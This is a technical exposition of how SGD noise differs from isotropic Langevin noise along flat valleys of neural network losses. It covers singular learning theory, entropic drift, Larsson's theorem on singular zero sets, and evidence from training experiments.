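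*Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (2026) compares the eigenvectors of C and H in the attention projections of a small transformer trained to classify sentiment. For the five largest eigenvalues, the two sets of eigenvectors had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.90, where 1 would mean identical subspaces. For eigenvectors 180 to 200, the overlap was about 0.1. So outside the steepest few directions, individual eigenvectors of H cannot be used in place of those of C. The low overlap does not prove that flat directions are noisy, because eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues mix easily. Other measurements relate the sizes of C and H by power laws, but the proof does not depend on these relations.

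### Why the circle cannot occur in a realizable model

A model is realizable if some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly. Realizability is the standard setting of singular learning theory. It excludes the circle, because all parameters with minimal loss in a realizable model give the same predictions, including those along the valley.

*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) shows by calculation how strong this condition is. In a realizable regression model, every optimal parameter predicts the same vector, so the log-likelihood ratio between any two of them is zero for every possible target. But on the circle, the ratio is zero only on average.

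Realizability is sufficient but not necessary. As the previous section explained, Watanabe's free energy formula requires the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio to be at most a constant times the excess loss, a condition called relatively finite variance. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) show in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* that, under this condition, any two optimal parameters assign the same likelihood to almost every data point. The two parameters have equal loss, so the average log-likelihood ratio between them is zero, and the condition then forces its mean square to be zero too.

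It follows that the loss on each data point is constant along a valley, so the per-sample gradient has no component tangent to the valley. The condition that guarantees the usual free energy formula therefore also guarantees that SGD has no noise along the valley floor. The circle is an exception to both the argument about SGD and the free energy theorem.

The formula changes when the optimal predictions differ. For a finite number of optimal distributions, Nagayasu and Watanabe show that the average free energy gains a term −μ√n, with μ > 0. This term arises because the posterior can concentrate on whichever optimum happens to fit the sample best. In one of their examples, a single sigmoid unit approximates a symmetric, trapezoid-shaped function, and its two best parameter settings produce mirror-image curves, one rising and one falling. The same effect appears for the circle, which has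 infinitely many optimal distributions. For 2,000 data points, it lowers the free energy by about 56 to leading order.

It is uncertain whether trained networks satisfy the condition. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption of relatively finite variance is for real data. The premise about SGD is better supported for valleys created by the network's symmetries, because predictions stay constant along those valleys for any data.

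### Rescaling symmetries and inactive units

A hidden unit with incoming weight b and outgoing weight a contributes abx to the output when it is active. The rescaling symmetry keeps the product ab fixed, so its tangent direction is (a, −b). The per-sample gradient is r·x·(b, a), and its component along (a, −b) is proportional to ab − ab = 0. When the unit is inactive, the gradient is zero. The component along the tangent is therefore zero for every data point throughout training, not only at a minimum. However, the valley is curved, so a finite step perpendicular to it still shifts the weights slightly along it, by an amount of order η².

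This result does not hold for Adam, which divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. For the single unit, these sizes are in the ratio b : a, so the rescaled gradient points along (1, 1) instead of (b, a). With a = 2 and b = 0.5, it is at 59° to the valley, whereas the SGD step is at 90°. Random changes in the sign of r therefore produce noise along the valley. *Dead Directions* identifies that Adam does not respect the symmetry and constructs a variant that does.

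If a unit is inactive on every training input, its output is zero on all of them, and small changes to its incoming or outgoing weights have no effect. These weights therefore give null directions on the training set, and plain SGD leaves them fixed as long as the unit remains inactive. An unusual test input may still activate the unit, in which case the same directions are not null on the population.

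If a unit is active but its outgoing weight a is zero, only its incoming weights are null. Changing them doesn't affect the output while a = 0, but changing a does, because a nonzero a passes the unit's activity to the output. SGD noise can therefore push a away from zero, and the incoming weights then receive gradients. The same kind of motion slightly off the valley floor occurs in the two-parameter example.

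### Dropout, augmentation and weight decay

Practical training often adds randomness beyond the choice of data points. This randomness can create noise along a valley if it changes the derivatives J, but not if it changes only the residual r.

Label noise adds a fresh random error to the targets at each step, which changes only r. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024) prove in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* that, for squared error, the resulting gradient noise is perpendicular to the set of parameters with zero loss. The proof above shows that this noise also has no component along any null direction z, since J(x)z = 0 makes that component zero for every r.

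Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each step, so it changes the function that SGD differentiates. We can treat the random mask of active units as part of the input, so a direction has no noise if moving along it changes no prediction under any mask. The rescaling symmetry of a single unit satisfies this condition, because a mask either removes the unit's contribution or multiplies it by a constant.

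A null direction that comes from redundancy between units does not survive dropout. Suppose that two units both pass on the input x, so that the prediction is (a₁ + a₂)x, and that the data are those of the two-parameter example, in which x contains no information about y. Without dropout, the valley is the line a₁ + a₂ = 0. Moving along this line shifts weight from one unit to the other without changing any prediction, so SGD has no noise in that direction. If dropout multiplies each unit's output independently by 0 or 2, with equal probability, the two contributions no longer always cancel, and the average loss at a distance s from the origin along the line becomes ½ + ½s². At s = 0, the gradient noise along the line has variance 1.

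Dropout thus restores the noise, but it also adds curvature that pulls SGD back towards a₁ = a₂ = 0, so SGD does not wander freely along the line. Shalova and colleagues prove a related result. In the limit of small learning rates and weak dropout, a network that starts near the set of zero loss drifts along it towards lower values of a penalty, and the random part of the motion vanishes. For a network with one hidden layer, the penalty is the sum of the units' average squared contributions. Adding minibatch sampling does not change this limiting behaviour.

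Which valleys dropout affects depends on where it is applied. Shalova and colleagues also analyse a linear predictor whose weight on each input feature is u² − v², with separate parameters u and v for every feature. Dropout on the inputs produces a penalty that varies with the weights but is the same for all pairs (u, v) that give the same weight. Moving between such pairs doesn't change the prediction under any dropout mask, so there is still no noise in that direction.

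Data augmentation applies random changes, such as shifts or crops, to the training inputs. The Fisher matrix is then averaged over the altered inputs, and it can have fewer null directions than the Fisher matrix for the original inputs. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, its weight in a linear classifier is a null direction. If random shifts sometimes make that pixel bright, the weight's gradient is sometimes nonzero, and SGD has noise along that direction. Augmentation cannot add noise along a direction that is null for every possible input, such as a rescaling symmetry.

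Weight decay adds κw to the gradient, where κ is a small constant, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. The added term is the same for every data point, so it contributes drift but no noise. Along a rescaling symmetry, it pulls a unit's weights a and b towards a² = b², where a² + b² is smallest for a fixed product ab.

In the straight valley, where the loss does not depend on v, weight decay multiplies v by 1 − ηκ at each step. With η = 0.01 and κ = 0.0001, v halves about every 693,000 steps and approaches 0 with no random spread. Langevin dynamics with the same weight decay settles into a normal distribution around 0 with variance T/κ. At T = 0.0005 this variance is 5, so v is typically about 2.2 away from 0, where SGD converges.

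## How isotropic Langevin dynamics spreads along a valley

Langevin dynamics has equal noise in every direction, including the null directions, where SGD has none. In the two-parameter example, with excess loss ½(1 + v²)u², this noise moves v directly. It also moves v indirectly by pushing u off the valley floor onto the walls, where the loss slopes along the valley. The combined motion follows a simple equation for v alone, and its long-run distribution is the one the volume count predicts.

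### Averaging over the transverse direction

For this loss, the Langevin equation at temperature T becomes two coupled equations,

du = −(1 + v²)u dt + √(2T) dW₁,

dv = −u²v dt + √(2T) dW₂,

with independent Brownian motions W₁ and W₂. Suppose for a moment that v stays fixed. The variance of u then changes at the rate 2T − 2(1 + v²)·Var(u), so it settles at T/(1 + v²). Settling takes a time of about 1/(1 + v²), which is at most 1, or 100 steps at η = 0.01. With T = 0.0005, v moves only about 0.03 in that time, so u reaches equilibrium long before v has changed noticeably.

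Over longer times, the average of u² can therefore replace u² in the second equation:

dv = −T · v/(1 + v²) dt + √(2T) dB,

where B is a Brownian motion. *Some remarks on free energy and coarse-graining* (2010) works through the same kind of averaging for a general loss with two parameters. Legoll, Lelièvre and Olla (2016), in *Pathwise estimates for an effective dynamics*, bound the error for a process that starts in equilibrium. They compare the true path of one coordinate with the path of the averaged equation under the same noise. The gap is small if the transverse coordinates settle quickly and the force along the valley depends only weakly on them. In the example, if a weak pull keeps v in a bounded range, their bound makes the gap proportional to √T over the time in which v moves a distance of about 1.

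A process with drift −A′(v) and noise √(2T) dB has a stationary density proportional to exp(−A/T). Here A(v) = (T/2) log(1 + v²), so the density is proportional to

(1 + v²)^(−½).

This function is the weight of each stretch of valley in the volume count. Its integral over the whole line is infinite, so v has a stationary distribution only if it is confined to a bounded range. If v reflects at −5 and 5, it spends about 62% of its time beyond |v| = 1, the same share as in the volume count.

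The same result holds for smooth valleys with more parameters. Let H⊥ be the matrix of transverse curvatures at a point of the valley, so that det H⊥ is 1 + v² in the example. The low-temperature Gibbs density along the valley is proportional to (det H⊥)^(−½), as *Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) proves for compact valleys. The corresponding motion is Brownian motion on the valley plus a drift that lowers log det H⊥. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) derive it in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* as a special case of a limit theorem for arbitrary noise.

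### The drift as an entropic force

The loss is constant along the valley floor, so it exerts no force in that direction. The drift comes from the time the process spends on the walls, and its average, −Tv/(1 + v²), vanishes at zero temperature.

This drift does not improve the fit, because the average excess loss is ½(1 + v²) · T/(1 + v²) = T/2 at every v. However, u ranges over a wider interval at v = 0 than at v = 5. Physicists call a force of this kind entropic because it points towards regions with more accessible states at equal energy.

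The standard physical example is a particle diffusing in a channel of varying width. Its position along the channel follows the Fick–Jacobs equation. *Kinetic Equations for Diffusion in the Presence of Entropic Barriers* recounts that Jacobs derived this equation heuristically and Zwanzig later gave it a firmer justification. Narrow sections act as barriers even though nothing blocks the particle there. *Entropic transport* (2009) notes that these barriers grow higher with temperature, whereas an ordinary energy barrier has a fixed height.

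The chance of finding the particle at the top of a barrier depends on the barrier's height divided by T. The height of an entropic barrier is proportional to T, so the temperature cancels. In the example, the barrier between v = 0 and v = 3 is (T/2) log 10, or 1.15T, so the density at v = 3 is 0.32 times the density at v = 0 at any temperature. Doubling T doubles the speed of both drift and diffusion without changing the final distribution. By contrast, if the valley floor itself rose by 0.005 at v = 3, the density there would fall by a factor of e¹⁰ at T = 0.0005 and e⁵ at T = 0.001.

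In the straight variant, the excess loss ½u² does not depend on v, so v has no drift and performs Brownian motion, with a uniform stationary density on a bounded range. The drift also depends on the coordinates in which the noise is isotropic. With equal noise in v and the straightened coordinate u′ = √(1 + v²) · u, Langevin dynamics has no drift along the valley.

### How long the spreading takes

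In the straight valley, the variance of v after time t is 2Tt. At T = 0.0005, v therefore reaches a standard deviation of 1 at t = 1,000, or after 100,000 steps at η = 0.01. In the curved example, the drift slows the spreading slightly, so the standard deviation of v is about 0.9 after the same number of steps from v = 0. At v = 3, the drift moves v by only about 0.15 in 100,000 steps, so it affects the long-run distribution but is hard to see in a single run.

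Spreading ten times as far takes a hundred times as many steps. *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Measures* (Gong, He and Shen, 2025) proves a general version of this scaling for closed, smooth valleys at low temperature. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Langevin dynamics comes close to equilibrium within a time of 1/(T · λ₁). Here λ₁ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which generalizes the second derivative to curved surfaces; it is not a learning coefficient. For a closed loop of length ℓ, λ₁ equals (2π/ℓ)². At T = 0.0005 and η = 0.01, 1/(T · λ₁) is about 500,000 steps for a loop of length 10 and 50 million for a loop of length 100.

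Extra flat directions do not necessarily slow this convergence. In a box of side 10 with k flat directions, each coordinate diffuses independently, and its average converges as fast as in one dimension. But extra flat directions can make it much harder to find a particular small region. With ten flat directions, the box contains 10¹⁰ cells of side 1, and a run of a million steps can visit at most one in 10,000 of them. If the region with the most volume around it occupies only a few cells, a run of realistic length may never come near it.

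Transverse directions have the opposite effect, because their entropic forces add up. If 100 transverse parameters all have curvature 1 + v², the average drift of v is −100T · v/(1 + v²). The stationary density is (1 + v²)^(−50), which has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the drift alone moves v from 3 to 0.1 in about 16,000 steps. So Langevin dynamics can find the wide part of a valley quickly if the valley narrows in many transverse directions at once, even when it's far too slow to explore the rest of the valley.

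Practical samplers run for much less time than they would need to explore a valley fully. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) estimates local learning coefficients with SGLD chains of 4,000 steps, a step size of 0.00005 and a localization strength γ of 0.01. Along an exactly flat direction, the injected noise accumulates a variance of 4,000 · 0.00005 = 0.2, or a standard deviation of about 0.45. The pull towards the starting point would eventually limit the standard deviation to 10, but only after about 4 million steps. Such a chain can measure the valley walls near its starting point but would usually miss a singular point several units away.

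The convergence theorems that *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) cites for SGLD with a decaying step size apply as the number of steps goes to infinity, so they offer little help for a run of this length. Deep linear networks have gradients that grow too quickly for such theorems, and Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a result that the usual discretization of Langevin dynamics diverges for these networks. The two-parameter example shows how divergence can begin. At η = 0.01, the gradient part of each step multiplies u by 1 − 0.01(1 + v²). Once |v| exceeds about 14, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the valley floor by more than the last.

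If two valleys are separated by a ridge, the time becomes exponential in the height of the ridge. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate the average time that Langevin dynamics takes to cross from one set of minima to another over a single ordinary saddle. For a loss with d parameters, this time is asymptotically

C · T^(λ − d/2) · (log(1/T))^(m−1) · exp(h/T),

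where h is the height of the saddle, C is a constant, and λ and m describe the whole set that the process is leaving. A ridge of height 0.01 contributes a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million, at T = 0.0005. The learning coefficient enters because the crossing time is the Gibbs weight of the starting valley divided by a measure of how easily the process passes the saddle. If λ is lower by ½ and everything else is equal, the process stays √2,000 ≈ 45 times as long.

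Volume therefore affects how long Langevin dynamics stays in a valley. Wang and Zhu prove this for isotropic noise and note that extending the result to SGD would require controlling noise that varies with the parameters.

### Valleys that cross

The smooth theory requires the same number of positive curvatures everywhere along the valley, so it fails where valleys cross. Larsson studies these singular points for any nonnegative real-analytic loss V, starting from a point where V is zero. His equation is

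dX = −β∇V dt + √2 dB,

in the limit of large β. This is the Langevin equation above with β = 1/T and time in units of 1/T. One unit of his time corresponds to 200,000 steps in the numerical example.

His worked example is V = x₁^(2k₁) · x₂^(2k₂), where k₁ and k₂ are positive integers. V is zero exactly on the two coordinate axes. If the process starts on the x₁-axis, away from the origin, then x₂ is the fast variable, with fluctuations of order β^(−1/(2k₂)). For a fixed x₁, x₂ settles into a density proportional to exp(−βV), and the average of βV is 1/(2k₂) regardless of x₁. This average is also the local learning coefficient on that axis.

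The drift of x₁ is −β times the derivative of V with respect to x₁, which equals −2k₁ · βV/x₁. Inserting the average of βV gives

dX₁ ≈ −(k₁/k₂) · (1/X₁) dt + √2 dB.

This is a Bessel process of dimension δ = 1 − k₁/k₂. For a positive integer δ, a Bessel process describes the distance of a δ-dimensional Brownian motion from the origin. The equation extends to other values of δ, and a smaller δ means a stronger pull towards 0. The process reaches the origin whenever δ < 1. It can leave again along the same axis if δ is between 0 and 1, but the pull is too strong for it to leave if δ ≤ 0.

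The table applies this to the two crossing valleys from the discussion of learning coefficients.

| Excess loss | Valley | Drift | Bessel dimension | Limiting behaviour at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u²v² | u = 0 | −1/v | 0 | stops permanently |
| u²v⁴ | u = 0 | −2/v | −1 | moves onto the line v = 0 and stays on it |
| u²v⁴ | v = 0 | −1/(2u) | ½ | returns to the line v = 0 on either side |

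For u²v⁴, the process leaves a line with λ = ½ and remains on one with λ = ¼. For u²v², both lines and their crossing have λ = ½, but the crossing has multiplicity 2, and the motion ends there. The smooth two-parameter example also has a drift close to −1/v at large v, but this drift falls to zero at v = 0 instead of becoming infinite, so v passes through the widest part of the valley.

Only in the limit is absorption permanent, meaning that the process never returns to the line it came from. With excess loss u²v⁴, the limiting process takes an average time of v²/2 to reach the origin from v, or 100,000 steps from v = 1 at T = 0.0005. At this temperature, however, the averaging already fails near v = 0.3, because u needs about 60 time units to settle there and v typically moves by 0.25 in that time. The process can also escape from the line v = 0. On the square −1 ≤ u, v ≤ 1, it spends about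 8% of its time at |v| > ½ in the long run.

### Larsson's general theorem

For a general loss, Larsson divides the zero set into strata, each containing the points with a particular pair (λ, m). One stratum is deeper than another if its λ is smaller, or if the two have the same λ and its m is larger. The volume of low-loss parameters shrinks more slowly around a deeper stratum. A bounded region contains only finitely many strata.

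Explicit equations are awkward for such sets, because even the Bessel processes in the worked case do not all have an ordinary stochastic differential equation at the origin. Larsson therefore uses Dirichlet forms. A Dirichlet form assigns a number to each pair of test functions f and g and thereby determines a diffusion. For Langevin dynamics it is

E_β(f, g) = ∫ ∇f · ∇g · exp(−βV) dx.

He proves that, for each stratum,

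β^λ · (log β)^(1−m) · E_β(f, g) → ∫ ∇f · ∇g dμ as β → ∞,

where the second integral is over the stratum. The functions f and g must have gradients tangent to the stratum and must be zero near any deeper strata. The measure μ is the limit of the Gibbs weights exp(−βV) dx after multiplication by the same power of β and log β. It is thus the dynamical counterpart of the volume count, with the same exponents as the free energy.

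The two-parameter example has a single stratum, with λ = ½ and m = 1, and μ has density proportional to (1 + v²)^(−½). The limiting form then determines the averaged equation for v derived above. On the x₁-axis of the worked case, μ has density proportional to |x₁|^(−k₁/k₂), which gives the drift −(k₁/k₂)/x₁.

Larsson also proves that each limiting form defines a Markov process with continuous paths on its stratum, which the process can leave only by reaching a deeper stratum or by leaving the region under study. This suggests that Langevin dynamics moves through successively deeper strata until it reaches the deepest one connected to its starting point within the zero set. It would not reach a still deeper stratum on a disconnected part of the zero set, because that requires crossing a ridge.

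Several parts of this picture remain unproved. Larsson does not prove weak convergence, that is, convergence in distribution of the random paths of Langevin dynamics to those of the limiting process. He identifies the motion on each stratum but does not join the separate processes into one, so the theorem does not determine what happens after the process hits a deeper stratum. In the worked case, μ has infinite mass near the deeper stratum, and this accompanies absorption. It is open whether μ always has infinite mass near a deeper stratum.

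The result also requires the loss to be real-analytic, which excludes networks of rectified linear units. V is the loss on a fixed data set, whereas singular learning theory derives its exponents from the population loss as the amount of data grows. These two losses can have different zero sets, as in the circle example.

Weight decay multiplies μ by exp(−γ|x|²/2), where γ is the decay strength divided by T, and adds a drift towards the origin along the stratum.

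Larsson suggests that the theorem may explain why stochastic gradient methods tend to find singular solutions. The case closest to SGD, where the noise covariance equals the Hessian, remains open. His proof relies on the symmetry of Langevin dynamics with respect to the known weight exp(−βV), and general noise breaks this symmetry.

In the example, the noise covariance can match the Hessian on the valley floor but not everywhere around it. The determinant of the full Hessian is u²(1 − 3v²), which is negative whenever u is not zero and |v| exceeds about 0.58, and a covariance matrix cannot have a negative determinant.

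## How SGD moves along a valley: drift with almost no diffusion

SGD has no noise along the floor of a valley, but it can still move in that direction. The noise across the valley keeps pushing the parameters up the walls. Where the valley changes width, the walls also slope slightly along its length, and over many steps this slope produces a steady drift. Langevin dynamics has a similar drift but also diffuses strongly along the valley, whereas SGD follows an almost deterministic path.

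### The drift in the two-parameter example

The excess loss is again ½(1 + v²)u². With v held fixed, the slope of the walls reduces the variance of u at the rate 2(1 + v²) · Var(u), and SGD noise adds variance at the rate (η/B)(1 + v²). The two rates balance when Var(u) = η/(2B), which is the nominal temperature T. The curvature 1 + v² cancels, so the variance of u is the same at every v, whereas under Langevin dynamics it is T/(1 + v²).

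The slope along the valley is u²v, and replacing u² by its average gives

dv = −Tv dt.

One step takes time η, so v changes by −η²v/(2B) per step on average. With η = 0.01 and B = 10, v shrinks by a factor of e every 200,000 steps. A run that starts at v = 3 reaches 1.8 after 100,000 steps and 1.1 after 200,000.

At v = 3 this drift is ten times as strong as the Langevin drift, −Tv/(1 + v²). The average excess loss under SGD is ½(1 + v²)T. Its derivative with respect to v is Tv, so SGD's drift, −Tv, is gradient descent on the average excess loss that its noise causes.

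In the straight variant, SGD never changes v. The substitution u′ = √(1 + v²) · u turns the curved valley into the straight one without changing the family of predictions, so whether SGD drifts along the valley depends on the parametrization.

### The limiting equation for a general valley

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They track SGD using a map Φ, which sends each parameter vector to the point in the valley that noiseless gradient descent with infinitely small steps would reach from there. Moving downhill along such a path leaves Φ unchanged, so in the limit of small learning rates only the noise changes Φ.

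In the example, the path from a point (u, v) near the floor ends at approximately v − u²v/(2(1 + v²)). From u = 0.02 and v = 1, it ends at v = 0.9999. The noise in one step has variance η²(1 + v²)/B in the u direction, so it raises the average of u² by that amount. The end point therefore moves by −η²v/(2B) on average, which is the drift found above.

Each step moves the end point by an amount of order η², so a run needs about 1/η² steps to travel a noticeable distance along the valley, compared with about 1/η steps to reach it. In 1991 Katzenberger proved a limit theorem for random processes that a strong drift forces onto a surface. The theorem gives the limiting motion in terms of the derivatives of Φ. Li and colleagues calculate these derivatives from the loss and prove that the position of SGD after t/η² steps converges in distribution to a process Y(t) as η goes to 0. Their theorem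 requires a smooth loss and the same number of positively curved directions at every point of the valley.

Let S be the covariance of one SGD gradient on the valley floor. Its tangent part is S_∥, its transverse part is S_⊥, and S_⊥∥ is the covariance between the two. Let P be the projection onto the tangent directions and H⁺ the pseudo-inverse of H, which inverts the positive curvatures and is zero along the valley. For any matrix M, write D(M) = Σ M_ij ∇H_ij, which measures how the curvatures change from place to place. The limiting equation is then

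dY = S_∥^(1/2) dW − ½ H⁺ D(S_∥) dt − P D(H⁺ S_⊥∥) dt − ½ P D(V) dt,

where V solves HV + VH = S_⊥, so that ηV is the covariance of the fluctuations across the valley. The first term is diffusion along the valley, and the second keeps this diffusion on the valley when it bends. The third term comes from correlations between tangent and transverse noise. The last is the drift that transverse fluctuations cause.

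If SGD has no noise along the valley, S_∥ is zero. Then S_⊥∥ is also zero, because a quantity with zero variance has zero covariance with every other quantity. Only the last term remains, so the limiting motion is drift without diffusion.

The table compares isotropic noise with SGD noise in a realizable model, where S = H/B. Here h is the curvature in a given transverse direction, and H⊥ is the matrix of transverse curvatures.

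| | Isotropic noise | SGD noise with C = H |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across the valley | T/h | T |
| Diffusion along the valley | Brownian motion | none |
| Drift per step | −(η²/4B) ∇ log det H⊥ | −(η²/4B) ∇ tr H |
| Drift per step in the example | −η²v/(2B(1 + v²)) | −η²v/(2B) |
| Average excess loss | T/2 per transverse direction | (T/2) tr H |

Both drifts lead towards flatter parts of the valley. One reduces the trace of H, which is the sum of the curvatures, and the other reduces the logarithm of the determinant, which is the sum of their logarithms.

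Li and colleagues' corollary for isotropic noise has a factor of ½ that should be ¼. Substituting isotropic noise into their general equation gives ¼, and only ¼ leads to the Gibbs density (det H⊥)^(−½). The informal estimate of the SGD drift in their introduction is also too large by a factor of two, although the corresponding corollary has the correct ¼.

Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, get the same factor from an independent calculation with discrete steps. They find that each SGD step lowers the trace by about (η²/4B) times the squared length of the trace's gradient. They also give the transverse variance at finite learning rates as η/(B(2 − ηh)). At v = 3 in the example, this is about 5% above T, so the small-step formula is accurate there.

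Momentum changes the speed of the motion but not its general form. *Flatter, Faster* (Cowsik, Can and Glorioso, 2022) derives a similar limiting equation for SGD with momentum. These results do not cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which can have noise along a valley.

### Evidence from training

Wei and Schwab looked for the drift in two image networks, PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG16, which they trained on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate and momentum. Starting from thousands of points along each run, they ran full-batch gradient descent until the training loss was about 0.005, then joined successive low-loss points with straight lines. After the first few epochs, the loss stayed close to zero along these lines, so training was moving within a connected valley. The trace of the Hessian fell on average along the path and kept falling slightly even when the validation loss rose, so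 a lower trace did not always mean better generalization.

A falling trace in these networks is consistent with the SGD drift but does not rule out a thermal explanation, since a falling determinant often lowers the trace too. Wei and Schwab therefore designed a four-parameter loss in which the trace and determinant tend to change in opposite directions. From the same starting point, noise with the shape of the Hessian lowered the trace, and isotropic noise lowered the determinant. Their isotropic noise acted only across the valley, so the experiment compares the two drifts without diffusion along the floor.

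Experiments with label noise show the drift on its own time scale. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proves that, with random errors in the targets, a parameter with zero training error attracts SGD exactly when it locally minimizes the average squared length of the gradient of the model's output among parameters with zero training error. For squared error, this average is proportional to the trace of H.

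In one test, a small ReLU network learned a curve through a few points. Without label noise, SGD converged to a curve of length about 5.2. With label noise, it first fitted the points almost exactly and then, over a much longer time, moved to a simpler curve of length about 4.3. In another test, SGD had to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements, starting from the identity matrix. The training error went to zero with and without label noise, but the test error went to zero only with label noise. Without it, the test error levelled off at a high value.

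Label noise is added artificially, but Blanc and colleagues point out that training with it is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a data set that contains each input twice, with targets y + δ and y − δ. No model can fit both copies, so the sampling noise never disappears. The noise also persists in the two-parameter example, because its targets are unpredictable.

### Noise that leaks into the valley direction

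Noise that acts in only some directions can spread to others, so SGD might still explore a valley. For example, in underdamped Langevin dynamics, which models a particle with mass, the random force acts only on the particle's velocity. But the velocity changes the position, and in the long run the position follows the full Gibbs density.

Whether noise spreads in this way depends on how the drift couples the directions. For a quadratic loss with constant noise, the noise reaches every direction if no eigenvector of H is a null direction of the noise covariance C (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025, *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*). This is a special case of Hörmander's condition. In a realizable model, C = H on the valley floor, so every null direction of C is also an eigenvector of H, with zero curvature. The condition therefore fails along the whole valley.

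This reasoning applies to the quadratic approximation of the loss. Away from the floor, per-sample gradients can have a small component along the valley, and SGD is usually slightly away from the floor. To estimate the resulting diffusion, suppose that the model predicts

u · (x₁ + v · x₂),

where x₁, x₂ and the target are independent standard normal variables. The excess loss is again ½(1 + v²)u², but the component of the per-sample gradient along v is now r · u · x₂, where r is the residual. Its variance is about u², which is T on average.

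At v = 0, each step therefore gives v a random displacement with variance η²T/B = η³/(2B²). With Langevin noise the variance is η²/B, which is 1/T = 2,000 times larger. Without the drift, over 200,000 steps the leaked noise would spread v by about 0.03 and Langevin noise would spread it by about 1.4. The drift stops the leaked noise from accumulating, so in the long run v fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of about √T, or 0.022, however long the valley is.

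In the original example, even this leak cancels to leading order. The prediction √(1 + v²) · u · x depends on the parameters only through √(1 + v²) · u, so all per-sample gradients at any point are parallel. To first order, the noise moves SGD back and forth along a single gradient path, and every point on that path has the same end point on the valley. The remaining variance is of order η⁴/B² per step. After 200,000 steps, the spread of v is only about 0.4% of its value.

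### Why the drift does not replace entropy

In the two-parameter example, SGD and the volume count favor the same point in the valley, v = 0. There is only one transverse curvature, so its trace and determinant are both lowest there. With several transverse curvatures, SGD and the volume count can favor different points.

Suppose that a model predicts

e^v · u₁ · x₁ + e^(−v/2) · u₂ · x₂,

again with independent standard normal inputs and targets. The valley is the line u₁ = u₂ = 0, and the transverse curvatures are e^(2v) and e^(−v). SGD follows the trace downhill:

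dv = −(T/2) · (2e^(2v) − e^(−v)) dt.

The drift is zero at v = −(log 2)/3, or about −0.23, and SGD approaches this point from both sides.

The determinant is e^(2v) · e^(−v) = e^v, so the Bayesian weight is e^(−v/2), which is largest at the most negative v the prior allows. The weight at v = −3 is four times that at v = −0.23. SGD started at v = −3 nevertheless drifts away from this high-weight region and passes v = −1 after about 130,000 steps. The volume depends on the product of the valley's widths, so a wide direction can make up for a narrow one. The trace depends mainly on the largest curvature, so SGD drifts away from parts of the valley that are very steep in even one direction. The learning coefficient is 1 throughout the valley, so it does not distinguish between these points.

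*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves a more extreme contrast in a model with d parameters that predicts Σ w_j² x_j. The data come from a sparse parameter vector (one with few nonzero entries). There are far fewer data points than parameters, so many dense vectors also fit the training data exactly. SGD with strong label noise and a suitable learning rate schedule recovers the sparse vector even from an arbitrarily large starting point.

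The result for Langevin dynamics applies when the true vector is zero and there are n ≤ d/3 data points. With high probability, the integral of exp(−L/T) is then infinite at every temperature, so no Gibbs distribution exists.

At distance r from the origin, the valley has n transverse curvatures that grow as r², so its width in each of these directions shrinks as 1/r. The valley itself has d − n dimensions, so the part of it at distance r grows as r^(d−n−1). The volume at distance r is therefore proportional to r^(d−2n−1), and its integral over all r diverges. Isotropic noise carries the parameters outwards because most of the volume is there. Noise with covariance proportional to the Hessian pulls them back towards the origin because the trace of the Hessian grows as r².

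HaoChen and colleagues also compared Gaussian noise with label noise in VGG19, an image network, on the CIFAR-100 data set. Large-batch training gave worse results than small-batch training. Gaussian noise of the best strength improved the validation error by only about 2%, while label noise improved it by about 15% and matched small-batch training. This supports the theoretical claim that the shape of the noise matters as well as its strength. The experiment does not show whether Gaussian noise helped less because it diffuses along the valley or because its drift is weaker.

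The drift need not minimize any quantity. Li and colleagues construct a circular valley, with noise only in the transverse directions, where the limiting motion circles at constant speed forever. No function can always decrease along this motion, because its value would have to be lower each time the motion returned to the same point. This example requires a noise covariance that isn't proportional to the Hessian, but it shows that noise-driven motion along a valley has no general counterpart to the free energy.

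### Drift along symmetry directions

The rescaling symmetry of a network gives a simple drift. For example, a linear unit with incoming weight b and outgoing weight a has output abx. An SGD step changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga, where g is the batch average of the residual times the input. Each step therefore multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²g².

The difference between a² and b² therefore shrinks towards zero, whatever the sign of g. For standard normal inputs and targets whose unpredictable part has variance 1, the average of g² near the minimum is about 1/B. With η = 0.01 and B = 10, a² − b² then shrinks by a factor of e every 100,000 steps. If the product ab stays at 1, SGD started at a = 2 and b = 0.5 moves towards a = b = 1, where the trace a² + b² is smallest.

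Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) generalize this calculation to a family of symmetries that includes rescaling in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They prove that, under suitable conditions, each set of parameters connected by such a symmetry contains exactly one point where the noise-driven drift vanishes. SGD moves towards this point from anywhere else in the set.

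The balance point can lie at infinity. For example, normalization layers often make the loss independent of the overall scale of some weights. Every gradient is then perpendicular to the vector of those weights, so each finite step makes the vector longer. Without weight decay, its length keeps growing.

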